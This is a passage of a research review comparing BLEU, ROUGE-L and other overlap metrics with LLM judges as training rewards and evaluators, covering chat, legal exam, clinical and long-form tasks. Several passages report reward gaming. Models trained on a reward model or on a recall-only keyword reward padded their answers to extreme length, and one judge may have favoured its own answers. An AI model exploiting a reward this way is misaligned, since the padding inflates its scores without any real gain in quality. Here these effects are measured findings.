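| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward raised the judge's scores for all three models. Random rewards served as a control because earlier work had found that even they can improve Qwen models at mathematics. Here they had little effect on the larger model and harmed the smaller one, so the gain from BLEU was not something that any reward would have produced.

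The result is less surprising given the row for longer imitation, where supervised training on the same references, with the same number of updates, matched or beat training with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models. The references evidently contained most of what the models needed to learn, and maximising BLEU was one way to learn it.

Changing the references affected the average more than changing the reward did. In the smaller runs, the average was 45.3 with the original references, 42.9 with o4-mini's, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's, which is no improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so its answers rarely avoided the brevity penalty. Using five references per prompt gave 44.2, higher than with any single synthetic reference but slightly lower than with the original ones.

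The human evaluation supports BLEU less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Two co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 answers from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B with answers from the version trained on the reward model. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if that annotator declared ties in more than 5% of cases, the model trained on the reward model won more often than it lost. Where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (Cohen's κ of 0.34).

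VeriScore, an automatic tool, separately checked the answers for factual errors by extracting their claims and searching the web for support. Its score combines the share of claims it could support with whether the answer made enough of them. The BLEU-trained model led the one trained on the reward model by 89.0 to 87.0 on LongFact and by 54.2 to 50.5 on AskHistorians, and the two were level on FreshQA. The tool is noisy. In one answer, it marked the claim that a woman had lived through the Great Depression as supported, then marked the same claim, reworded slightly, as unsupported. Still, the scores show no sign that the BLEU-trained model had learned to match phrases at the expense of facts.

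### Models trained on ROUGE-L

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) seems to contradict these results. Li, Chang and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 chat models with ROUGE-L as the reward, and an LLM judge rated both models lower after training. The study shares an author with the BLEU experiments.

The study's main purpose was to test PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that reads a reference and an answer and predicts a rating from 1 to 5. PrefBERT learned from 19,000 rated answers. The researchers also trained models using BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model as rewards. The prompts came from ELI5, Alpaca and LongForm. Alpaca is a set of instructions answered by the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. In LongForm, the references are existing documents, and a language model wrote instructions to fit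 them.

GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 with the reference in its prompt. Four of the paper's authors also graded answers to 150 of the test prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Training | GPT-4 judge | Human graders | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat version of Qwen2.5-3B) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
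| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

After the model was trained on ROUGE-L, its rating from the judge fell by 0.22, whereas its rating from people rose by 0.10. A rise of 0.10 over 150 prompts is too small to show that the model improved, but it doesn't support the judge's lower rating either. The human ratings also need some caution. PrefBERT's overall rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three separate datasets are 3.5 to 3.6, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

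The judge made a much larger error on the model trained with the reward model, rating it highest of the six when people ranked it second to last. During training, the reward had risen with length until the answers reached the 1,024-token limit, and GPT-4 evidently gave higher ratings to long answers too. People complained of padding. ROUGE-L was the better guide in this comparison because it never led the model to write longer answers.

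ROUGE-L made answers more generic and raised the share of repeated word pairs from 4.7% to 8.6%. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, the ROUGE-L model defined each one but did not sort them. The judge's score fell further for the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, dropping from 3.21 to 2.62, though nobody collected human ratings for it.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to a weak signal, because average ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training. An early draft by Liang, Li and colleagues, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, gives an example of two answers to a prompt that asked for 66 words. People rated one answer 4 and the other 1, and their ROUGE-L scores were 0.08 and 0.06. But the better answer still scored higher, and GRPO rescales the differences within a group, so a small gap is enough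 unless noise reverses the order. The reward model ranked this pair incorrectly, giving 0.22 to the better answer and 0.37 to the worse.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies used different metrics, so differences between BLEU and ROUGE-L may explain some of the contrast. But when Chang and colleagues trained on the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L, the model averaged 41.6, well above the 34.3 it started from. They did not train on ROUGE-L alone.

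The references are a more likely cause. Training a model to imitate its references uses no metric, so it shows how much the model can gain from the references themselves. One pass of this training improved all three models in the BLEU study. In the PrefBERT study, it lowered the judge's rating by one point and the human rating by more than that. The references in that study were forum posts, old GPT-3 answers and web documents, which were worse than what the chat model could already write. A reward that moves answers towards such texts is unlikely to improve them, and a metric that measured closeness perfectly would do more harm than a noisy one.

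The starting models differ in the same direction. Chang and colleagues started with models that had little or no training as assistants, so they could learn a lot from a decent reference. Even after training on BLEU, these models scored below the developers' released chat versions. Li and colleagues started with chat versions of that kind.

The judges differ too, but that probably matters less. GPT-4 was given the same references that ROUGE-L used, which should have favoured the ROUGE-L model, but it still gave that model lower scores.

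Shi and colleagues separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the references. They also started from a chat model, Llama 3 8B, but took their references from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Imitating these references raised Llama's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, from 25.0 to 53.9. So a chat model can gain a great deal from references if they are better than its own answers.

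The researchers then trained the model further on pairs of answers. For each of 60,000 prompts, the model wrote five answers, a scorer picked the best and worst, and training made the best more likely relative to the worst. Only the scorer changed between runs. The ROUGE scorer averaged ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

| Scorer | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
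|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model as its own judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model as its own judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

With strong references, training on ROUGE improved both models even after they had learned to imitate those references. Training on scores from a judge that read the same references improved them more. ROUGE produced about 60% of the judge's gain on Arena-Hard and about a tenth of it on AlpacaEval. However, an LLM judge also scores both benchmarks, which favors models trained on a judge's scores. The 710-word answers in the PrefBERT study show how misleading that can be. Shi and colleagues report no human ratings of their trained models.

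### Later tests of BLEU as a reward

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the BLEU training with 10,000 prompts and references written by GPT-4o-mini. On five benchmarks, two of which test whether answers obey explicit constraints, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, compared with 12.6 for random rewards, 36.3 for imitation and 37.3 for a reward model. The ordering was the same for the 3-billion-parameter model. BLEU again produced most of the reward model's gain, but this time it fell clearly short of both the reward model and simple imitation.

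*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found a wider gap between the released BLEU-trained models and its own models, which had the same starting points but were trained with a reward model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the BLEU-trained model averaged 19.7 over chat and creative writing, and the paper's model averaged 30.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 11.6 and 24.0. This is weaker evidence about BLEU because the paper's models also wrote out a plan before answering and had different training data.

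Jiang and colleagues then looked for an overlap reward better than BLEU. A language model lists the key points of each reference and picks the keywords that express them, about 15% of the text. For each key point, the reward is the longest common subsequence of keywords in the answer and the reference, divided by the length of the longer keyword sequence. This is close to ROUGE-L computed only on the keywords. Small programs check length and formatting separately. With both parts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8, higher than with the reward model.

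Tests on the 3-billion-parameter model show which parts were necessary:

| Version of the reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Full version, three references | 31.1 |
| One reference | 30.7 |
| Randomly chosen words instead of keywords | 27.0 |
| No reward for content | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, in any order | 17.8 |
| BLEU, for comparison | 23.8 |

The number of references hardly mattered, while the choice of words made a difference of about four points. The collapse in the second-to-last row happened because the model wrote extremely long answers to include as many keywords as possible. That version of the reward is pure recall, like Lin's original ROUGE, so it doesn't penalize extra text.

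Overlap can also be a good reward when the compared text is short and its exact wording matters. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), a model reads an answer and tries to reconstruct the instruction behind it, and the reward is the similarity between the reconstructed and real instructions. A word-level F1 score worked better than BERTScore. Dropping one word from an instruction, such as a number or a "not", can change its meaning, but a metric that compares meanings loosely can still score the two versions as similar.

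## Legal exam answers and clinical notes

The format of a legal exam answer or clinical note determines the order of the text and much of its vocabulary, so a good answer probably shares more words with the reference than a good chat response does. If so, overlap scores should agree more closely with LLM judges here than on forum questions.

### German law exams

In a German law exam, candidates read a description of a dispute and write a legal opinion on it. For each point, they name a rule that might apply, define its conditions, check the facts against each condition and state the result.

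*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models available in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and open models such as Llama 4. The models answered 15 newly written legal exams, 581 exams published in a journal for law students, and 531 short questions that call for a yes or no and a brief explanation.

GPT-5.4-mini graded the exam answers with an expert's reference solution in its prompt. It awarded up to 100 points across ten criteria, including 20 for the correct result, 15 each for legal knowledge and applying the law to the facts, and five for language and citation form combined. The prompt included instructions to give credit for defensible solutions that differ from the reference and not to penalize the same mistake twice. For the short questions, the judge used a four-part rubric, with 40 points for the right decision.

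The table shows how each metric correlates with the judge's scores. The first three columns of figures are Pearson correlations over all individual answers, and the last is a Spearman correlation over the 12 systems' average scores. METEOR is an overlap score that can also match word stems and synonyms. MoverScore is a neural metric similar to BERTScore.

| Metric | New exams (180 answers) | Published exams (6,959) | Short questions (6,365) | System level, new exams |
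|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| MoverScore | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 | – |

Nagl and colleagues do not name their ROUGE or BLEU variant, so these figures can't stand in for ROUGE-L or BLEU-1.

On both sets of exams, ROUGE follows the judge's grades for individual answers better than any of the metrics that compare meaning. Sentence embeddings, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, do worst. They mainly capture the topic, and every answer to an exam discusses the same dispute, so their scores barely separate the answers.

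Nagl and colleagues attribute the strength of the overlap metrics to the exam style, since good answers and references share statutory citations and a fixed sequence of steps. The citations and definitions within those steps are a better explanation than the sequence alone. The prompt told all 12 models to follow the sequence, and wording that every answer contains can't separate good answers from bad ones. On the published exams, 11% of the answers from open models applied the wrong legal rules, compared with 3% from the leading closed models. An answer built on the wrong rule will lack the reference's paragraph numbers and definitions, so the legal error lowers its word overlap with the reference.

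Overlap scores agree less with the judge on the short questions than on the exams. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found the reverse, but their short answers were mostly labels. Here each answer is a yes or no with an explanation of about 75 words, and a quarter of the yes-or-no decisions were wrong. An explanation can use all the right terms and still reach the opposite conclusion. Llama 4 had the highest average ROUGE on these questions (0.175) but ranked ninth with the judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest (0.147) and ranked third.

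### Longer answers and the ranking of systems

The correlations over individual answers also reflect differences between systems. Weak models wrote short exam answers, which can lower both BLEU and ROUGE. The table lists seven of the 12 systems tested on the new exams.

| System | Judge (0–100) | ROUGE | BLEU | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 0.193 | 0.065 | 1,422 |
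| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 0.207 | 0.070 | 1,349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 0.194 | 0.101 | 1,830 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 0.180 | 0.094 | 2,355 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.6 | 0.167 | 0.045 | 1,252 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 | 0.182 | 0.083 | 2,012 |
| Llama 4 | 37.8 | 0.143 | 0.014 | 691 |

BLEU ranks the systems almost exactly by length. Over all 12, average word count has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with BLEU, 0.68 with ROUGE and 0.60 with the judge. A partial correlation estimates how much of the relation between a metric M and the judge J remains once length L is held constant:

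r(MJ, given L) = (r(MJ) − r(ML) · r(JL)) / √((1 − r(ML)²)(1 − r(JL)²))

Controlling for length in the published system averages lowers BLEU's correlation with the judge from 0.69 to about 0.48, which is not distinguishable from zero with 12 systems. ROUGE's correlation falls less, from 0.88 to about 0.80. Nagl and colleagues report that controlling for length also weakens the correlation for individual answers without removing it, but they give no figures.

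A ROUGE correlation of 0.88 is close to a second judge's. Nagl and colleagues had five other models grade the same answers, and those models' rankings of the systems correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. On the published exams, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.97, although it matched the grades of individual answers less closely than ROUGE did.

The overlap scores also help expose a possible mistake by the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which ranked its own answers slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. DeepSeek's answers scored higher with all five other judges and on both ROUGE and BLEU. The gap was only 2.5 points, so this is weak evidence of favouritism, but with only one judge there would have been no reason to check the ranking.

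### Resemblance to the reference

The judge reads the reference solution, so it might reward answers just for resembling it. Human grades are one way to check for this. Nagl and colleagues selected 45 solutions to the new exams, three per exam: one by a participant working without AI, one by a participant using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing its origin. The highest and lowest grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

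The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with the reviewers' average grade.

| Score | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Over all 45 solutions, BLEU correlates with the human grades at 0.70 and ROUGE at 0.68, so the relation between overlap and the judge's scores isn't a peculiarity of the judge. For the solutions written by models, all three overlap scores correlate more strongly with the reviewers' grades than the judge's scores do. But with 15 solutions, the 95% interval around the judge's correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the order of the four scores could easily change in a larger sample.

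Nagl and colleagues then subtracted the human grade from the judge's grade for each solution and correlated the difference with overlap. The correlations were negative (−0.54 for BLEU, −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.43 for METEOR), whereas a judge that gave extra credit for overlap would have produced positive ones. They conclude that the judge gives solutions with high overlap less credit than people do.

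The figures may also be negative because the judge uses a narrower range of grades than people do. Suppose people give three solutions 20, 50 and 80 points, the judge gives them 35, 50 and 65, and overlap rises from the first to the third. The judge's grade minus the human grade is then 15, 0 and −15, which correlates negatively with overlap even though the judge and the people rank the solutions identically. The published averages suggest that the judge's range was narrower. Human graders gave Llama 4 an average of 19.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 77.6, while the judge's averages were 37.8 and 56.1. The comparison is rough because people graded only one or two solutions from each system and the judge graded 15.

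ROUGE and the judge agree more than their correlations with human grades would predict. On model-written solutions, ROUGE correlates with the human grades at 0.68 and the judge at 0.64. If the qualities captured by the human grades were all that ROUGE and the judge had in common, their correlation would be the product of those figures, about 0.44, but on the 180 model answers it is 0.69. The excess could come from length or from the reference solution, but the estimate depends on 15 human-graded answers and can't separate the two.

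The human grades also depend on the reference. The reviewers and the judge used the same rubric, which awards full marks for the result when it matches the reference solution or is defensibly equivalent. The reviewers, the judge and the metric therefore all rely on one expert's solution, much as the REALSumm graders relied on one summary. Nagl and colleagues note that the judge and the reviewers diverged most on presentation and on results reached by a different line of reasoning. A second reference for each exam, written by another expert using a different line of reasoning, would show how much of the agreement depends on the first.

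### The alternative annotator test

A correlation of 0.76 does not settle whether the judge can replace a human grader, because human graders also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that measures the LLM against that disagreement:

1. At least three people grade a sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they check whether the LLM's grade or that person's grade is closer to the grades of the others.
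3. They calculate the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as the person, called ρ_LLM, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM, called ρ_human.
4. They test whether ρ_LLM is greater than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human grading, and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate ω is the share of people against whom the LLM wins, and the LLM passes if ω is at least 0.5.

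The allowance means that an LLM can win against someone whose grades are slightly closer to the group's than its own.

In *BenGER*, Nagl and colleagues used five reviewers and set ε at 0.15. On the 30 human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers, so its ω was 0.60 and it passed. It was at least as close as one reviewer on 68% of 19 solutions, while that reviewer was at least as close as the model on 32%. Against another reviewer, the shares were 48% and 52%, and the result was no longer significant after the correction. Claude Opus 4.7 also had an ω of 0.60. The value was 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and zero for Qwen3.5-397B.

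With five reviewers, ω can only change in steps of 0.20, so a single reviewer can decide between a pass and a failure. Each reviewer graded between 14 and 21 of these solutions, far fewer than the recommended 50. Excluding two solutions that Opus had failed to grade raised GPT-5.4-mini's ω from 0.60 to 0.80. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the pass a promising direction, not an established result.

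On the 15 solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini did not win against any reviewer, partly because each reviewer had graded only seven to 11 of them. It was at least as close as one reviewer on six of nine solutions, which was not enough to count as a win. But it was at least as close as another reviewer on only one of 11, which is hard to explain by the small sample.

A model can do well on the test by giving grades close to the human ones, even if it ranks the answers poorly. When Calderon and colleagues applied the test to the expert ratings in SummEval, none of six models from 2024 passed with a plain prompt. GPT-4o had the highest Pearson correlation with the experts (0.54) but an average ρ_LLM of only 0.48, while Mistral 7B had a correlation of 0.12 and an average ρ_LLM of 0.62. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the ratings being unevenly distributed. If most summaries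 get similar grades, a model can stay close to the experts by giving the usual grade, without distinguishing good summaries from bad. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed when four graded examples were added to the prompt, probably because the examples showed them how the experts used the scale.

For the same reason, the test can't be applied to raw ROUGE scores. A ROUGE of 0.19 and a grade of 65 out of 100 are on different scales, so someone would first have to convert ROUGE to the human scale. That the judge passed the test in *BenGER* therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than an overlap score.

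*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor for studies in which different people grade different items. *BenGER* is such a study, since three of its five reviewers graded each solution. The new test repeatedly draws a sample of items, with at least three human grades for each. It then replaces one of those grades with the LLM's and compares how well the grades agree before and after. In the default version, the LLM passes if the replacement can be shown to raise disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, roughly twice as many as Nagl and colleagues had. Across 20 datasets, LLM judges passed in 35% of judge-dataset pairs with the standard prompt, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt.

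### A jury and clinicians

Clinical notes also follow set forms, and here Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore and LLM judges directly with clinicians. They did this for MedHELM, a collection of 35 tests of medical work. Their LLM jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded. Each model rated a text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine ratings.

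Twenty clinicians rated a sample of the same texts on the same three criteria, with at least two clinicians per text. The sample contained 31 notes on role-played medical visits from the ACI-Bench dataset and 25 answers to patients' questions from MEDIQA-QA. The table shows agreement with the clinicians as an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), with 95% intervals in brackets.

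| Texts | LLM jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) |
| Visit notes | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) |
| Answers to patients | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) | 0.34 (0–0.71) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

The jury ranks first overall, but on visit notes ROUGE-L does better than both the jury and BERTScore, and nearly as well as another clinician. On answers to patients, which have no set form, ROUGE-L falls well behind the jury and BERTScore. This fits the idea that fixed formats help overlap metrics. With so few texts, though, the intervals for the three automatic scores overlap almost completely, and the order on visit notes could be chance.

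These coefficients also look higher than Pearson's correlation, which *BenGER* uses, would on the same data. When two sets of scores have equal spread, the coefficient that Bedi and colleagues use equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is Pearson's correlation. The jury's 0.47 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.31, and ROUGE-L's 0.36 to about 0.22.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other, but the jury had an advantage. They compared the jury with the average of the clinicians who rated a text, but compared each clinician with only one other clinician. An average is easier to agree with because it contains less individual noise.

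### SOAP notes

A SOAP note records a medical visit under four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models write such notes from 326 conversations. Each model wrote them with and without its reasoning mode, and with and without one example note from the same dataset, for a total of 12 combinations.

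Faisal scored the notes with seven metrics: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, METEOR, chrF++ (which counts shared character sequences as well as words), BERTScore and a clinical version of BERTScore. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, were given the conversation and a reference note and graded each note from 1 to 5. The averages below weight the three conversation datasets equally.

| Model | Reasoning | Example note | ROUGE-L | Average of seven metrics | GPT-5.4 mini judge | Gemma judge |
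|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | No | 0.319 | 0.515 | 4.10 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | No | 0.321 | 0.506 | 3.99 | 4.50 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | No | No | 0.309 | 0.498 | 3.95 | 4.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | Yes | 0.332 | 0.527 | 4.08 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | Yes | 0.343 | 0.521 | 3.95 | 4.59 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | No | Yes | 0.330 | 0.517 | 3.92 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | No | 0.268 | 0.454 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
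| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | No | 0.314 | 0.500 | 3.97 | 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Yes | No | 0.306 | 0.494 | 3.93 | 4.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | Yes | 0.290 | 0.484 | 3.60 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.332 | 0.512 | 3.96 | 4.70 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Yes | Yes | 0.322 | 0.506 | 3.93 | 4.54 |

Faisal reports that the metrics and the judges support the same conclusions, and on the main points they do. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scores highest on the average of the seven metrics and with both judges, and all three scores drop sharply when it reasons. Its ROUGE-L score also drops, but DeepSeek scores higher than GPT-5.4 on ROUGE-L in all four conditions. Without reasoning or an example, the difference is only 0.002, which is too small to be meaningful.

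Most of the agreement comes from that one drop. Over the 12 combinations, ROUGE-L and the GPT-5.4 mini judge have a Pearson correlation of 0.85 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.47. Without the two combinations in which GPT-5.4 reasons, the Spearman correlation falls to about 0.08. For the Gemma judge, it falls from 0.67 to 0.42. The remaining ten combinations may be too close in quality for any method to rank reliably, since the GPT-5.4 mini judge's average scores for them are all between 3.92 and 4.10. The two judges still agree fairly well on those ten, with a correlation of 0.70.

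The example note shows how a fixed format can raise overlap without a matching gain in quality. It raised ROUGE-L in all six comparisons but lowered the GPT-5.4 mini judge's average in five of them. Faisal's prompt allowed the models to take only style and organisation from the example, but a note in the house style of its dataset will share more words with the reference. Most of the reductions in the judge's average were tiny, however, and they came from the two smaller datasets. On the 250 synthetic conversations in the largest dataset, the example raised the judge's scores for all three models when they didn't reason. One of the smaller datasets has only ten conversations but makes up a third of the average, so lowering one grade there by one point lowers the average by 0.03. No clinician graded these notes, so it is unclear whether the judge's scores or ROUGE-L better reflect the example's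 effect on quality.

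## Essays, reports and stories of thousands of words

Essays, research reports and stories don't follow a set form as clinical notes do, so overlap scores should do worse on them. They are also harder for LLM judges, which must keep track of far more text. Few studies have compared either kind of score with human ratings on texts this long.

### HelloBench and its checklists

Que, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *HelloBench*, collected 647 prompts that call for long outputs: 200 open questions, 100 documents to summarise, 147 chat requests, 77 stories to continue or rewrite, and 123 prompts for new stories, screenplays, essays and articles. They also built a judge, HelloEval, which works as follows:

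1. The researchers write a checklist of four to seven questions for each type of prompt. For a news summary, one question is whether it covers all the important information in the article.
2. Five annotators answer each question about an output on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, then give the output an overall score from 0 to 10.
3. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict the overall score from the answers: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The researchers keep every weight positive and rescale the weights to add up to 100. For news summaries, ease of reading gets 6 and accuracy gets 18.
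4. GPT-4o answers the checklist for a new output, and a program adds up the weighted answers.

The table shows how HelloEval and nine other methods correlate with the annotators' overall scores. Repetition-4 is the share of four-word runs that occur more than once, and Distinct-4 measures how many different four-word runs a text contains for its length. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for GPT-2, an older model, to predict.

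| Method | Spearman's ρ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| HelloEval | 0.319 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Same checklist, equal weights | 0.257 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GPT-4o, single grade, checklist in the prompt | 0.154 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Perplexity | 0.108 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o, single grade | 0.081 | 0.03 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.038 | 0.32 |
| METEOR | 0.016 | 0.66 |
| Repetition-4 | −0.048 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.056 | 0.14 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | −0.068 | 0.07 |

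The correlations for ROUGE-L and BLEU are indistinguishable from zero. But the comparison covers only the benchmark's summaries, probably because they come from existing datasets that include references, while the other tasks have none. Most of the seven models averaged between 400 and 900 words per summary, so the comparison is not direct evidence about essays of several thousand words.

All the correlations are low partly because the summaries were similar in quality. The seven models' average human scores run only from 7.30 to 7.89. The p-values also imply inconsistent sample sizes. Most fit a sample of about 700 texts (seven models times 100 documents), but those for HelloEval and the equal-weight version fit only about 230. With 230 texts, the 95% interval for HelloEval's correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.43.

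### The head start in the human scores

HelloEval has an advantage because Que and colleagues fitted its weights to human scores on outputs from four of the seven models in the comparison. The advantage is probably small. Each type of summary had about 80 outputs for fitting six or seven weights, which limits overfitting. Equal weights, which need no fitting, still reach 0.257, so the fitting accounts for at most 0.06 of the 0.38 gap between HelloEval and ROUGE-L.

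A judge that uses the checklist has a larger advantage because the annotators answered the same checklist first and based their overall scores on it. ROUGE had a similar advantage on REALSumm. GPT-4o's single grade without the checklist is a fairer test of an ordinary LLM judge, and its correlation of 0.08 is lower than perplexity's.

The results are similar for the seven models' average scores. These correlate with the human averages at 0.96 for HelloEval, 0.32 for GPT-4o's single grade and 0.29 for ROUGE-L. Only HelloEval's correlation is distinguishable from zero, which with seven models requires a value above about 0.79. The single grade ranks Mistral Large, the annotators' favourite, sixth and GPT-4o-Mini first. HelloEval and the single grade both come from GPT-4o, yet their rankings of the models correlate at only 0.39. HelloEval's and ROUGE-L's rankings correlate at 0.36, so changing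 the judge's procedure altered the ranking about as much as replacing the judge with ROUGE-L.

### Matches by chance

Overlap scores lose information in long texts because common words match whatever the texts are about. Suppose two unrelated texts of equal length use a certain word at the same rate and in random places, so that each contains it λ times on average. BLEU-1 counts the smaller of the two actual counts as matches. The expected share of occurrences that find a match is close to λ when λ is far below 1, and close to

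1 − 1/√(πλ)

when λ is above about 5. The table applies this to three words. The first is about as frequent as "the" in English.

| Frequency of the word | 10-word texts | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 36% | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 48% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 48% |

If two ten-word sentences share a word that occurs only once in every 1,000 words, that is good evidence that they are related, but two 10,000-word reports would share most such words even if they were unrelated.

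ROUGE-L's ordering condition only partly prevents chance matches, since copies of the same word can't be in the wrong order. Two unrelated 1,000-word texts share about 56 occurrences of "the", which alone puts ROUGE-L at 0.056 or more. In the ELI5 experiments by Krishna and colleagues, answers to randomly chosen questions scored much higher, at about 0.16. The summaries in HelloBench, which are at least about the right document, average between 0.142 and 0.166. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different genres and numbers of references.

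The high floor is a problem because it varies with an output's length and style, and this variation can be larger than the differences due to content. The seven models' ROUGE-L averages differ by at most 2.4 points on a 100-point scale.

The other difficulty is finding a useful reference. One prompt in a story dataset describes a mirror that shows your future soulmate beside you, but you see only yourself. A comedy and a ghost story could both be excellent answers, yet comparing them wouldn't show how good either one is. Many essays and stories have no reference at all.

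### Judges on research reports, surveys and fiction

LongJudgeBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests judges on much longer outputs. It contains 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets with human judgements. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight judge configurations, with lengths in tokens.

| Task | Average length | Plain prompt | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
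| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Research reports with tables, figures and layout | 10,131 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 28,758 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 28,758 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Clinical reviews, insight | 4,764 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Long reasoning, correct or not | 3,053 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

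Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and prompt have an average accuracy above 0.60, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averages 0.67. A judge can have an accuracy below 0.50 without being worse than guessing, because a tie counts as an error unless the human scores also tie. On the research reports with tables and figures, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.35 but a positive rank correlation of 0.35 with the human scores. Refusals and prompts too long for the model also count as errors.

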